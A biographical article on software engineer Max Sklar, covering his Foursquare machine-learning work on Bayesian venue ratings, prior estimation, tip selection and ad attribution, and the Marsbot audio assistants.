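# Max Sklar: From Machine Learning at Foursquare to The Local Maximum

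## Education, teaching and first jobs

Max Sklar is a New York software engineer who joined the location company Foursquare in 2011 and built rating, recommendation and ad-measurement systems there. Sklar started the podcast The Local Maximum in 2018 and later co-founded Hopscotch Labs, which makes BeeBot, an audio app that tells users about nearby people, places and events.

Sklar was building machine learning (software that derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write each one) into a consumer phone app about ten years before chatbots made the subject familiar. Sklar later drew on that work to explain the field to outsiders. In *About the Local Maximum Podcast*, Sklar promises an account of AI "that an average person can understand".

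Little information is available about Sklar's years before Foursquare, and most of it comes from Sklar. Sklar's CV is the source for the dates of degrees and jobs. Two biographies from 2012, QCon New York's *Max Sklar, Machine Learning Engineer, Foursquare* and InfoQ's *Max Sklar on Machine Learning at Foursquare*, repeat the degrees, but speakers usually supply such notes themselves, so these biographies add little independent confirmation.

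### Yale and Stickymap

Sklar graduated from Yale in May 2006 with a bachelor's degree in computer science. In *Episode 11*, a recording of a 2018 talk to Yale's computer society, Sklar names Dana Angluin, a machine learning theorist, as adviser. From 2004 to 2006 Sklar hosted a talk show on WYBC AM, the student radio station. Sklar said in *Using Reflection Podcast*, an April 2018 conversation with a former colleague, Mark Weiss, that the show was called "Max and the Wiz" and mixed campus and national news with an occasional science and technology segment. Sklar was "pretty sure" that one segment in 2005 covered self-driving cars.

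Stickymap, a website, was the project that pointed most directly to Foursquare. Sklar began it in 2005 as a senior project, according to *Bayesian foundations* (2019), an interview on the programming podcast Talk Python to Me. Google had just started letting other websites embed its maps. Visitors to Stickymap placed small icons with messages on such a map so that together they would annotate their own neighbourhoods. Sklar knew nothing about web development at the time and bought a manual at Barnes & Noble.

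Work on the site continued after graduation. In *Fixed Stickymap Today*, Sklar recalls taking several weeks' leave from a job in 2008 to develop it further, and in the 2019 interview he said the project wound down around 2008 or 2009. It was therefore probably active from 2005 to about 2009, although the pages stayed online much longer. When Google cut off the old version of its map software, about eight years after deprecating it, Sklar spent a day moving the site to the new version. Visitors could again browse the old markers but could not add any.

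Stickymap never became a business, and Sklar has said that its users were mostly friends. It left behind messy files of coordinates and user-written text. Sklar started using Python to clean them, and later used it for some of the statistical work.

### Wireless Generation, Yodle and NYU

Sklar's first job after Yale, from June 2006 to January 2009, was at Wireless Generation, a Brooklyn education technology company now called Amplify. Its software ran on Palm Pilot handheld computers, helping teachers assess young children's reading and mathematics and then advising them on instruction. Sklar built mobile applications and data dashboards. Education specialists and testing companies wrote the rules for the advice by hand, and the engineers implemented them. Sklar had taken a machine learning course at Yale and hoped the company might move toward using it, but told Weiss that the chance to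 work on it never came.

Sklar worked from February 2009 to February 2010 at Yodle, which sold search-engine marketing to businesses. Sklar's project there was Yodle Local, a local search application that has since closed. Its subject was closer to Stickymap's, but it was meant to send customers to Yodle's clients, and in Sklar's view a product with that purpose would never become a great recommendation engine.

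Sklar completed a master's degree in information systems at New York University in May 2011, with courses split between the computer science department and the Stern business school. Sklar chose the degree partly to avoid spending three more years on nothing but computer science, and became interested in machine learning during the program. Sklar took data mining at Stern and then machine learning with Yann LeCun, whose work on convolutional neural networks underlies much of image recognition. Sklar liked how open-ended machine learning was. Engineers aren't given a specification, so they have to decide what the machine should learn and how to measure whether it has learned it.

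Sklar's first teaching job was also at NYU, as an adjunct instructor in data structures from 2010 to 2013. This is the standard course on how programs organise information in lists, trees and tables so that they can find and change it quickly. The job overlapped with the end of Sklar's master's degree and the first two years at Foursquare. Sklar returned to teaching at NYU more than a decade later. According to the 12 June 2024 entry in Play Podcasts' episode list for *The Local Maximum with Max Sklar*, Sklar would teach data structures there the following semester. The notes for a September 2025 episode again mention teaching, along with Hopscotch Labs, in a short personal update. Between the two periods at NYU, Sklar taught a course on Bayesian thinking at a data science summer school in Lviv, Ukraine.

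In the summer of 2010, Sklar had to help a beauty salon in Manhattan's Nolita neighbourhood promote itself online for a Stern class on electronic communities. Sklar found Foursquare while looking through the available services and concluded that it was what Stickymap should have been. Both relied on the public to fill in a map, but Foursquare had made doing so into a game. After Dennis Crowley, the company's co-founder, gave a talk at NYU, Sklar sent Crowley a long email. Crowley replied by asking whether Sklar was by any chance a "machine learning superstar", and Sklar decided that the answer had to be yes.

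Sklar is the only source for that anecdote, but the question fits the period. In May 2011, the month Sklar started, The Next Web's *Foursquare growing at 1 million users per month* (2011) described a company of 60 employees "focusing on machine learning". It is very unlikely that all 60 were, but the description suggests that Crowley wanted to talk about the subject. Sklar more or less made up the job title "machine learning engineer" for a LinkedIn page, to signal an engineer who still shipped server code but specialised in models.

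### Foursquare in 2011

Crowley had tried the idea once before, with Dodgeball. It began as a graduate thesis project at NYU and let people text their whereabouts to friends; Google bought it in 2005 and closed it in 2009, according to an encyclopedia entry in the digital library SolarSPELL. Crowley and Naveen Selvadurai started Foursquare for smartphones that same year.

Foursquare was built around the check-in, a user's record of being at a particular place. *I'm the Mayor of My House* (Lindqvist, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2011), a Carnegie Mellon study published in the month Sklar joined, describes how it worked. The app used the phone's location to list nearby places. The user picked one, or added it if it was missing, and the app notified the user's friends by default. Check-ins earned points and badges. Whoever had checked in to a place on the most days out of the past 60 became its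 "mayor", and some cafés gave their mayor a discount. Users could also leave short notes on a place, called tips, which usually suggested something to do or order there.

In that study's survey of 18 users, 14 named friends as the app's main benefit, five mentioned points, badges or mayorships as a motive, and only one said the main attraction was finding new places. A sample this small, recruited mostly through Craigslist, is weak evidence about a service with millions of users. Still, the answers fit how the app worked at the time, as a social game that also included a city guide.

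Foursquare was already trying to change the balance. In March 2011 it replaced the app's tips section with a button called Explore, which accepted searches such as "date night". Ortutay (2011) reported in *Check in lately?* that Explore might also recommend a new burrito joint based on a user's check-in history or what friends liked. In Fox Business' *Foursquare 3.0 Aims to 'Make Cities Easier to Use'*, Crowley said the company was taking almost half a billion check-ins from the previous year and "recycling" them for users. Local search gave the company a second use for the location data the game had produced.

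Explore was among Sklar's early projects. A June 2012 redesign of the app made Explore one of three main buttons and added likes, according to Search Engine Land's *Foursquare Rolls Out App Redo* (2012). By 2016, Foursquare had fully separated discovery from check-ins. In *Detecting Trending Venues Using Foursquare's Data*, Yang and Sklar call Foursquare a "search and discovery tool" and place check-ins in a sister app, Swarm.

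### Sparse data and Bayesian inference

By May 2011 Foursquare held about 600 million check-ins, but such data are unevenly distributed. A stadium or a famous museum collects thousands of visits, while the average bagel shop gets a handful. Users vary in the same way, and even among the 18 people in the Carnegie Mellon survey, the number of check-ins ranged from 16 to 1,201. A recommender has to assess the bagel shop too, despite having little data about it. According to QCon New York's page for a talk Sklar gave in 2012, an interest in Bayesian methods grew out of the problem of drawing inferences from sparse information and quantifying the uncertainty that remains.

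Bayesian inference means starting from a stated degree of belief, the prior, and revising it by the rules of probability as data arrive. Sklar's example in the Talk Python to Me interview was a fire alarm. Suppose the chance of a fire in the building today is one in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. If a real fire would almost certainly set off the alarm, then multiplying each prior by the probability of hearing the alarm gives about 1 in 100,000 for "fire" and about 1 in 1,000 for "no fire". The second is a hundred times the first, so the probability of a fire, given the alarm, is about 1 percent. That is roughly a thousand times higher than before the alarm rang, and still low. (Sklar would leave the building anyway, since checking costs little and being wrong could cost a great deal.)

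In *Reading into Scarce Data*, a set of slides from about June 2012, Sklar compared a roulette wheel with a restaurant. A sensible person learns almost nothing about the wheel from four reds in a row, but quite a lot about the restaurant from four good meals in a row. The data look identical, but the conclusions differ because of what the person believed beforehand and how firmly. Nearly everyone starts out confident that the wheel is fair, while nobody is that confident about a restaurant they have never tried.

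The slides turn this into arithmetic by starting the count above zero. Before any real ratings come in, each venue receives some imaginary likes and dislikes, and the real ones go on top. The following numbers are an illustration, not Foursquare's formula. Take a prior worth 7 likes and 3 dislikes:

| Venue | Real likes | Raw share | With the prior added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 out of 3 | 100% | (7 + 3) / (10 + 3) = 10/13 | 77% |
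| B | 90 out of 100 | 90% | (7 + 90) / (10 + 100) = 97/110 | 88% |

Venue A ranks higher on raw share, based on ratings from three people, but B ranks higher once the prior is included. The prior adds 10 imaginary ratings to each venue, which make up 10 of the 13 ratings behind A's score but only 10 of the 110 behind B's. At ten real ratings, the evidence and the prior would count equally. The data gain weight gradually as ratings accumulate, so there is no particular number at which a venue becomes knowable.

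The method can be derived from Bayes' rule. A beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* describes beliefs about *p*, the unknown share of visitors who would like a place, by giving each value a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The probability of a particular run of *m* likes and *n* dislikes is p^m × (1−p)^n. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, which gives another beta distribution with parameters *a* + *m* and *b* + *n*. Its mean, by the formula in a Stanford University lecture on the subject, is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, which is the score in the table. The uncertainty, calculated from the same lecture's variance formula, is a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for venue A and 3 for venue B.

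Someone has to choose the 7 and the 3, and Sklar concedes in his slides that the choice is subjective without other data. Foursquare had data on a great many other barbecue restaurants, so even if it knew little about one of them, a program could search for the prior that made all the past counts most probable. The search produced a prior of 7.5 likes and 0.9 dislikes when applied to the first likes and dislikes after the June 2012 redesign.

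That prior would reverse the order in the table. Venue A would score 10.5/11.4, or 92 percent, and venue B 97.5/108.4, or 90 percent. People clicked "like" so freely that the typical place started at 89 percent, which makes 90 out of 100 ordinary and three out of three slightly promising. A prior learned from data is less arbitrary than one picked by hand, but it reflects any oddities in the data. In Sklar's results, for example, the 14th Street post office in Manhattan scored 80 percent with one dislike and no likes. Sklar marked the list as unfinished and noted that it lacked more than a week of ratings, a way to interpret visits by people who left no rating, and better use of what people wrote in their tips.

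## Ratings, recommendations and statistical research

### The 10-point venue rating

In November 2012, about five months after Sklar's slides on likes and dislikes, Foursquare began scoring venues out of 10. The slides had used two kinds of evidence, and the launched rating used many more. The Next Web (2012) listed tips, likes, dislikes, popularity, loyalty and local expertise, plus almost 3 billion check-ins from over 25 million users. Foursquare calculated the score from what visitors did and wrote instead of asking them for stars, and claimed that this spread venues out better than star ratings, which tend to bunch in the middle. Foursquare's help page *Location Ratings* pairs the number with a plain sentence, such as "People have mixed feelings about this place."

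Sklar built the first version and wrote its algorithm, described in Sklar's CV as "a variant of logistic regression". Logistic regression weights each piece of evidence, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 becomes 50 percent, 2 becomes 88 percent and −2 becomes 12 percent. The program learns the weights from examples where the answer is known. For a venue, it would most naturally predict whether a visitor likes the place, using evidence such as repeat visits or the wording of tips. The CV gives no details of the variant or of how Foursquare turned its output into a score out of 10.

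Evidence from people's behaviour makes up for the scarcity of likes, but it is harder to interpret. Repeat visits, for example, are a good sign for a restaurant but mean very little for a post office. Written feedback is also hard to interpret. In Toth's interview *Ratings and Marketing Attribution at Foursquare with Max Sklar*, Sklar discussed the problem of classifying it as positive or negative, and of doing so in several languages.

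The ratings also changed too slowly. As Yang and Sklar put it in 2016, the top restaurants in New York don't vary from month to month, so Per Se, Thomas Keller's expensive restaurant, was always near the top while most users would have got more from a new coffee shop around the corner. Stephanie Yang and Sklar therefore built a trend signal out of check-ins, visits that the app detected in the background, saves to a list, tips, photos and explicit feedback. They calculated two numbers for each type of activity:

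- The first comes from a straight line fitted through 56 days of daily counts. They divided the line's slope by its standard error, which is large when the counts jump around. Two Istanbul restaurants, Suppa and Kafe Pi, had similar slopes, but Kafe Pi owed much of its activity to a single event and so scored lower.
- The second is a running total in which older activity fades. A check-in from 56 days ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from 112 days ago counts a quarter.

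They put all these numbers on a common scale and added them with weights chosen by hand. Two of them, the trend in background visits and the trend in tips from "vetted accounts", made up more than 60 percent of the signal. The vetted accounts were a handful of celebrities and food blogs with large followings. Their tips also bring in visitors, so one blogger could raise both trends. Foursquare added the signal to its core ratings and to weekly lists of trending places. Yang and Sklar report that emails with these lists drew far more clicks than the industry average, but they give no figure, and they did not test whether people liked the trending places better after visiting.

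### Events, tips and the taste graph

Recommending events requires more current data. In September 2012, Sklar, Blake Shaw and Andrew Hogue presented a paper at the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems on recommending interesting events from live check-ins. To detect an unusual crowd, a program needs an estimate of the usual one. *Fast MLE Computation for the Dirichlet Multinomial* (Sklar, 2014) describes how Foursquare made this estimate. The model divided the week into 168 hours, gave each venue an initial weekly pattern learned from many similar venues, and updated the pattern as check-ins arrived.

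Like the imaginary likes and dislikes in the venue scores, the prior keeps a few early check-ins on a Friday night from determining a new bar's expected pattern. Against such a baseline, a full nightclub is unusual on a Tuesday morning but not on a Saturday night. A surge doesn't show whether the event is good or whether it is a private party. Four years later, Yang and Sklar wrote that Foursquare had implemented the detection successfully, but they didn't measure how often it was right.

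Unlike a measure of popularity, a recommendation should depend on who is asking. *System and method for providing recommendations with a location-based service*, a US patent granted in November 2015, covers this kind of personalization. Its inventors are Justin Moore, Noah Weiss, Benjamin Lee, Blake Shaw and Sklar. The first claim, as reproduced by RPX, describes a service that locates the user's phone, collects nearby venues, and orders them using the user's own activity, the activity of connected users, and information about the venues. This broad claim defines the patent's legal scope but gives little idea of how well the ranking worked.

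A new venue has no history to rank it by. Sklar worked on this problem with academic researchers, including D'Silva and Noulas. Their paper, *If I build it, will they come?*, uses mobility data to predict visits to new venues.

After choosing a place to recommend, the app also had to select which of the place's tips to show. *Timely Tip Selection for Foursquare Recommendations* (Sklar and Concepcion, 2014) describes a system that filtered tips by language, estimated their quality from hand-labelled examples, and took the user's tastes and friends into account. Most of the paper is about how the system then matched tips to the time of day. Sklar and Kristian Concepcion learned what suited each time from "shouts", the short updates that people attach to check-ins, because a shout is usually about what someone is doing at that moment.

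They counted how often each phrase appeared in each of the week's 168 hours. To compare two phrases, they multiplied their shares for each hour, took the square root of each product, and added the results. This sum, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical weekly patterns and 0 for patterns that never overlap. "Turkey sandwich" scored 0.929 against "lunch". Among Thai shouts, noodles scored 0.884 and pig's feet 0.827. Comparing a phrase with all shouts combined showed whether it was tied to particular hours.

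Each time-sensitive phrase then got a score for each hour, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the share of the phrase's uses that fell in that hour and the share of all shouts that did. A Dirichlet prior kept rare phrases from getting extreme scores. A score of zero means the phrase is as common as usual in that hour. One tip at Veselka, a Ukrainian restaurant in the East Village, mentioned that it never closes and suggested pierogi after a night out. For midnight on Sunday the scores were 1.2 for "24/7", 0.6 for "turn up", 0.3 for "night out" and −0.6 for "pierogi". They add up to 1.5, so the app would treat the tip as timely. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a total of 1.5 corresponds to a combined ratio of about 4.5. Adding the scores also counts a fact twice if the tip has two phrases for it.

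"Burrito" looked less tied to lunch and dinner than it should have, because its counts included every "breakfast burrito", so Sklar and Concepcion made "breakfast burrito" a separate term. When they extended the method from hours to seasons, film releases tied "James Bond" to mid-November and "Star Trek" to June. They dealt with this by looking for years that differed from the others. "Rangers" peaked in both summer and winter because a Texas baseball team and a New York hockey team share the name. Sklar and Concepcion left that problem for future work.

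They tested the system on 825 tips, which they had labelled by hand as timely, neutral or untimely for breakfast, lunch, dinner and late night. Of the tips it marked as timely, 71.3 percent had been labelled timely, and it found 74.5 percent of all the tips with that label. For untimely tips the figures were 74.7 and 67.0 percent. These error rates are tolerable because a mistake only shows users a slightly odd suggestion. But the paper doesn't compare the system with a simpler method or report whether users preferred the tips it chose. Foursquare later rebuilt its tip ranking for a different reason. According to Foursquare's *A Word of Advice*, ranking by popularity kept old tips at the top, where they collected still more votes, and ranking by date did nothing to ensure quality.

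The language tools behind this work had other uses. According to Sklar's CV, Sklar started Foursquare's text-processing pipeline and, after more engineers began using it in 2013, helped them handle more languages and build the "taste graph". This graph connected places with the things people liked about them, such as a dish or outdoor seating, so that the app could match places to a person's tastes as well as to a category like "restaurant". The CV does not specify how much of this work was Sklar's and how much was colleagues'. Sklar was still presenting the data in December 2015, at an urban data science workshop in Cambridge. In *Talk on Foursquare Location and Taste Data at Cambridge*, Sklar (2015) expected more and more apps to use such contextual data over the next few years.

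### A faster way to learn a prior

The ratings, weekly patterns and phrase scores all depend on a prior, and Foursquare learned its priors from data. With two categories, such as likes and dislikes, the prior is the beta distribution from Sklar's 2012 slides. The Dirichlet distribution extends it to any number of categories. It has one parameter per category, which acts like a count of imaginary observations. In a Dirichlet-multinomial model, each venue has its own proportions, drawn from a shared Dirichlet distribution, and its observed counts are drawn from those proportions. Sklar's 2014 paper presents a faster way to find the parameters that make all the observed counts most probable.

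Take parameters *a* for likes and *b* for dislikes. Before any data, the chance that a venue's first rating is a like is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After one like, the chance that the next is also a like rises to (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability of a venue's whole record, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Two likes and one dislike contribute

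ln *a* + ln(*a* + 1) + ln *b* − ln(*a* + *b*) − ln(*a* + *b* + 1) − ln(*a* + *b* + 2).

The program has to compute such sums for every venue, adjust *a* and *b*, and repeat until the result stops improving. With millions of venues, rereading the data at each step takes most of the time.

Sklar noticed that the same terms keep coming back. Suppose three venues have the records (2,1), (1,0) and (3,0), with likes first. All three have at least one like, so ln *a* appears three times. Two of them have more than one like, so ln(*a* + 1) appears twice, and one has more than two, so ln(*a* + 2) appears once. It is enough to count how many rows exceed each value:

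| Rows in which the count exceeds | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dislikes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row total | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Without the trailing zeros, the tables are [3,2,1] and [1] for the categories and [3,2,2] for the row totals. The function to maximise is now

3 ln *a* + 2 ln(*a* + 1) + ln(*a* + 2) + ln *b* − 3 ln(*a* + *b*) − 2 ln(*a* + *b* + 1) − 2 ln(*a* + *b* + 2).

A million venues with no more than three ratings each would make the numbers in the table larger without adding columns. After the program reads the data once, the time each step takes depends on the number of categories and the largest row total. Each step uses the Newton-Raphson method, which uses the slope and curvature of the function to calculate how far to move. The answer is the same as before, and only the time to reach it changes. The tables for two batches of venues can also be added together,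 so several machines can share the counting, or a program can update its estimate as data arrive.

Sklar compared this method with Fastfit, a software package by Thomas Minka of Microsoft Research, on simulated data with three categories and 10 observations per row. With enough rows, the new method was more than 1,000 times faster. With 5,000 rows, it lost its advantage once each row held close to 10,000 observations, because the tables get wider as the counts grow. The method therefore suits a service with a huge number of small venues, but a few venues with many observations, such as stadiums, could make the tables very wide. Sklar suggested sampling those rows or handling them separately. Hanna Wallach had used a similar precomputation with a different search method in 2008, and Sklar's paper credits her work.

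In *Fast Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Supervised Classification for the Beta-Liouville Multinomial* (2020), Steven Lakin and Zaid Abdo of Colorado State University independently tested Sklar's method and extended his tables to a related model. The model has one more parameter, which relaxes the Dirichlet-multinomial's assumption that more of one category means less of every other. They found Sklar's method the fastest when there were many rows, few categories and few observations per row. With 5,000 parameters, however, a single step took almost 60 seconds, while a standard approach using fast array operations took only a few. Sklar's analysis had predicted that time would grow in proportion to the number of categories, but the 2014 tests also went wrong at very high numbers, which Sklar thought might be a memory problem. The method therefore suits data such as likes and dislikes or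 the 168 hours of a week, but is a poor fit for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

### Measuring what an advertisement caused

Ad attribution estimates how many people visited a shop because of an ad. According to Sklar's CV, Sklar formulated and developed Foursquare's machine learning algorithm for this in 2017, and the company launched it in 2018. An interview page, *AI For Growth*, gives Sklar's job title as Head of Machine Learning Attribution. The patent application for the method, *Visit Prediction* (2020), lists Sklar, Robert Stewart, Runxin Li, Adrian Bakula and Ely Spears as inventors.

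Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is misleading because advertisers choose their audience. A sandwich chain aims its ads at people who live near its shops or already eat there, and they would visit more often than average even without an ad. Foursquare had tried to allow for this by matching the two groups on age, gender, media market and recency. In a company post that Best Practice AI quotes, Foursquare said the new system used more than 500 attributes, including past visits, distance from the store, day of the week and the apps a person used.

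Nobody can observe what people who saw the ad would have done without it, so the model estimates the probability that each of them would have visited the chain on a given day anyway. Adding these probabilities gives the number of visits to expect without the ad, and the model attributes any visits beyond that number to the ad. Suppose 100,000 people see an ad and 1,150 of them visit the next day. If 0.6 percent of everyone else visited, a simple comparison would attribute 550 visits to the ad. But if the model estimates that 1 percent of this audience, or 1,000 people, would have visited anyway, it attributes only 150 visits to the ad.

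The result depends on the quality of that 1 percent. If the advertiser picked its audience using something Foursquare couldn't see, such as a list of recent customers, even 500 attributes would leave some of the difference in place, and the ad would look more effective than it was. Withholding the ad from a random part of the audience and checking the model's estimate against that group would test for this, and Foursquare's description of the 500 attributes can't replace that test. Scoring mistakes can also mislead. On Talk Python to Me, Sklar described a model for predicting store visits that got perfect scores because the scoring treated a prediction of zero probability as infinitely good. Foursquare has since said that it fully re-architected the attribution system, so Sklar's account describes the product as it was at launch.

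### Correcting a known sampling bias

After the launch, Sklar wrote up another problem with the attribution model. On any given day, people who don't visit a particular chain outnumber those who do by several orders of magnitude. Training on all the non-visits is slow and adds little, so Foursquare discarded most of them, which makes visits look far more common than they are.

*Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (Sklar, 2022) explains the trade-off with an imaginary collection of 2,000 photos of lions and 400,000 photos without lions. Keeping a random quarter of everything leaves only 500 lion photos to learn from. Keeping all the lion photos and a quarter of the rest leaves 2,000 lion photos among 102,000. This should produce a much better model with nearly the same amount of computation, but one that overestimates how likely a photo is to contain a lion. That error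 might be acceptable in a photo app, but not in an ad measurement product, whose customers are paying for the probability itself.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The chance of seeing a label in the reduced data is proportional to its true probability multiplied by the rate at which such cases were kept. Say that 1 percent of people visit, and that Foursquare keeps every visit and one in ten non-visits. Out of 10,000 people there are 100 visits and 9,900 non-visits, of which 990 remain, so visits make up 100 / 1,090 of the reduced data, or about 9.2 percent. Sklar's formula gives the same result from the true odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101:

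0.0101 / (0.1 + 0.0101) ≈ 0.092.

In the example of the 100,000 people who saw an ad, a model that treated this figure as accurate would predict about 9,200 visits. Because there were only 1,150, the ad would seem to have driven thousands of customers away.

Working backwards is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a visit to the probability of no visit. Logistic regression computes the log-odds as its weighted total *z*. In the reduced data, the log-odds are ln(100/990), or about −2.293. Adding ln(0.1), about −2.303, gives about −4.595, which is ln(1/99), the log-odds of a probability of exactly 1 percent.

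Sklar builds the correction into training instead of applying it afterwards. In the formula for the probability of a visit, e^z / (1 + e^z), he replaces the 1 with the sampling ratio, here 0.1. The program fits this altered formula to the reduced data, and the weights it learns describe the full population. For ordinary logistic regression with one fixed ratio, both methods give the same model because the correction only shifts the constant term. Building it in matters more when the ratio varies from case to case, for example if Foursquare had kept more of the non-visits by people who live near a store. Without the correction, the model's weights could then reflect the sampling rule as if it were a difference in how those people behave.

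Sklar cites earlier work by Maher Maalouf and others on the adjustment for logistic regression. The 2022 paper adds a general derivation that also covers models with more than two outcomes or a continuous outcome. It contains no experiments, and the evidence that the method works in practice is Sklar's statement that Foursquare used it in its attribution product. The method requires engineers to know the sampling rates and to keep or drop each case independently of the others. Drawing an exact quota of cases violates the second condition. Sklar left that problem, and samples that include some cases more than once, for later work.

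## Assistants that speak first: Marsbot to BeeBot

Explore and the venue ratings served people who had already opened an app to look for somewhere to go. In 2015 Sklar began working on software that learns where a person goes and offers suggestions unprompted. He has built three such products with Dennis Crowley: Marsbot in 2016, Marsbot for AirPods in 2020 and BeeBot in 2025.

### Marsbot

Marsbot was an app for iPhone and Android that sent its recommendations by text message. Sklar was its technical architect. His 2017 essay *Marsbot and Chatbots* describes a personal assistant that needed very little input from its user. The app tracked where people went and inferred what they liked, occasionally asking a question to fill a gap. When someone stopped at a place, it could text them what to order there or where to go next.

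That required the phone to detect which place it was in, using Foursquare software called Pilgrim. In a farewell post for Foursquare (2021), Crowley recalled the goal as a check-in button that nobody had to press, and said this was impossible in 2010 because of GPS accuracy, battery use and the limits on what iPhone apps could do in the background. Other engineers worked on Pilgrim for years, and Marsbot also used Foursquare's existing recommendation systems. A biography at Libertarianism.org, *Max Sklar*, lists the Marsbot app among the things Sklar built. In his own essay, Sklar shares the credit with Crowley and Marissa Chacko, the product manager.

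Users could text back, and most of Sklar's lessons come from those exchanges. Recognising a complaint that a restaurant is "too far" is useless unless the program can also find somewhere closer, which Marsbot could. Sklar therefore advised bot makers to decide first what actions a bot should be able to take. Simple rules could interpret messages at the start, and sophisticated language AI would be worth adding only once the bot had many actions to choose from. This advice still mostly holds, because a current language model can understand almost any complaint about a restaurant, but the app still needs good data and a search that can act on it.

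Marsbot could also respond to "too expensive", but it handled only one command at a time, so it couldn't process a message that made both complaints. Sklar wanted users to be able to keep objecting, with reasons, until they and the bot settled on a place. Many people chatted with Marsbot anyway and seemed to be trying to make friends with it. Sklar later conceded that it wouldn't pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, but said it had some good hidden jokes.

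Technology reporters liked Marsbot, and Mashable put it among the 12 best apps of 2016, alongside Pokémon Go, but its user base stayed small. Sklar doubted that a "bot store" would ever bring bots an audience, and thought a bot could stand out only by learning something very specific about its users. Even a popular bot would have to go from a curiosity to a tool people relied on, and he didn't claim to know how. Engadget's *The Foursquare founder's new app is an AI-powered 'DJ' for neighborhood updates* (2025) calls Marsbot "short-lived", but Sklar said in October 2020 that it was still running.

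### Marsbot for AirPods

Crowley was already interested in an audio version in 2016. Sklar couldn't build one alone because he wasn't a front-end engineer, and Foursquare had no research team dedicated to the job. He moved on to ad attribution and then left the company. Mark Weiss, in his introduction to the Using Reflection interview, which Sklar reposted, puts Sklar's time there at "almost 8 years at Foursquare starting in 2011", and Sklar has said he was away for the first half of 2019.

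During those months Crowley and a few colleagues at Foursquare Labs, the internal research and development team, started on the audio app. Crowley also appeared on Sklar's podcast and, as Sklar tells it, more or less tried to recruit him during the interview. Sklar agreed and spent that summer at Foursquare Labs developing the location technology with an intern. The team had trouble finding someone to build the app itself until Anish Kumar, an iPhone engineer, joined in November. It had no Android engineer, so there was no Android version. The team planned to launch the app on 11 March 2020, just as the pandemic shut everything down, but released it that October instead.

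Sklar explained how it worked a week later in episode 142 of the podcast, *The Newest App for Augmented Reality from Foursquare, Marsbot for AirPods*. Augmented reality usually means glasses or a phone screen that lay images over the real world. The team used sound because people already walked around wearing headphones, and any headphones would work, despite the app's name. A user passing a café might hear that it was the top-rated coffee shop in Greenwich Village, or get a piece of local history from the History Channel. The 10-point rating that Sklar had first built for Foursquare helped here, since places rated 9.0 or higher usually had something to play.

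Users could also record clips of up to five seconds and leave them at a shop, a park or any other point on the map. The team had planned to use only computer speech until Sklar, by then an experienced podcaster, tried leaving a recording of his own voice and found it far more exciting than anyone had expected. For a demonstration in Brooklyn's Fort Greene Park, he left a message at every venue there, many of them trees. When two users passed each other, each could hear the other's name or a clip the other had chosen, like the music that plays when a baseball player comes up to bat. Sklar's clip was the introduction to The Local Maximum.

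The first Marsbot only had to detect that someone had stopped somewhere. The new app had to speak while the person was walking past the door, so Sklar used two stages. The first was a large geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers an action when a phone crosses it. Crossing this one made the phone update its location more often but played no audio, because the person might still be far away. In the second stage, the app used those updates to calculate the angle of approach and whether the person was coming closer, leaving or making a U-turn. It played the audio when the person reached the right spot.

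Some rough numbers show why both stages help. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 84 metres in a minute, so a phone that checked its position once a minute could miss a whole row of shops. Checking every five seconds would cut the gap to 7 metres, but doing that all day would use a lot of battery. With a geofence, the phone needs the frequent checks only near a place that has something to play. (These intervals are illustrative, since Sklar didn't give the real ones.)

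Sklar wanted to be able to mark an X on the sidewalk and have the audio start as the user stepped on it. The app sometimes came close, but at other times GPS drifted or Foursquare's map had the venue in the wrong place, and the user heard about something across the street.

Foursquare had never stored audio before, which created some smaller problems. Sklar named each file with a hash, a code computed from the file's contents, and added the user's ID. Identical recordings have identical hashes, so without the ID, one person deleting a clip could have deleted someone else's copy. He also sent the audio with each message so that the phone didn't have to fetch it separately and recordings would play as smoothly as computer speech.

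In Foursquare's *Introducing Marsbot for AirPods*, Crowley set out the app's rules for interrupting people. It paused podcasts, turned down music and never spoke during calls. It was supposed to speak only a few times a day, and some days it might say nothing. It was also supposed to say no more than ten syllables at a time, but that limit must have been loose, because the post's example about Blue Bottle Coffee has 26.

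Everyone could hear every clip, and users couldn't choose whose to hear. They could flag offensive clips, but Sklar knew this arrangement wouldn't work with a large audience. There were so few clips, however, that strict filtering would have left almost nothing to listen to.

The app never reached a large audience. Crowley had presented it as a prototype that wasn't meant to reach even 10,000 users. In The Letter Two's *Foursquare’s Founder Revives Audio Vision With BeeBot* (2024), he puts its peak at "a couple of thousand". Even if 2,000 users had all lived in New York, a city of more than 8 million, only about one in 4,000 residents would have had the app. Sklar had hoped to be out walking one day and hear that a stranger nearby was using it, but that would rarely happen at that density.

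The Letter Two blames the pandemic for the app's end. The pandemic probably hurt an app for people out walking, but the first Marsbot, which launched before it, had also stayed small.

Like Marsbot, Marsbot for AirPods was recognized more than it was used. It was a 2021 Webby nominee for Best Use of Augmented Reality. The credits on the Webby Awards' *Marsbot for AirPods* page list ten people: Crowley, two designers, two communications staff and five engineers, one of them Sklar.

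### Leaving Foursquare

It isn't clear exactly when or why Sklar left Foursquare for good. He was there for the October 2020 launch, and the Webby credits still list Foursquare as his employer. His 2022 paper on sampling bias lists his affiliation as Local Maximum Labs, so he most likely left in 2021 or 2022, though the affiliation doesn't show when he resigned. Crowley stopped working full-time at the company in the summer of 2021 and stayed on as co-chair of the board, but Sklar's reasons for leaving may have been unrelated to Crowley's.

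Crowley's reason was that many of the things he still wanted to build didn't fit neatly into "the Foursquare of 2021". By then the company had nearly 400 employees and more than $100 million in annual revenue, and supplied location technology to thousands of apps and brands. MarTech's *Marsbot is Foursquare for AirPods* describes the consumer app as mainly a source of data for the business of selling analytics to other companies, which was very different from running an experiment for a few thousand walkers.

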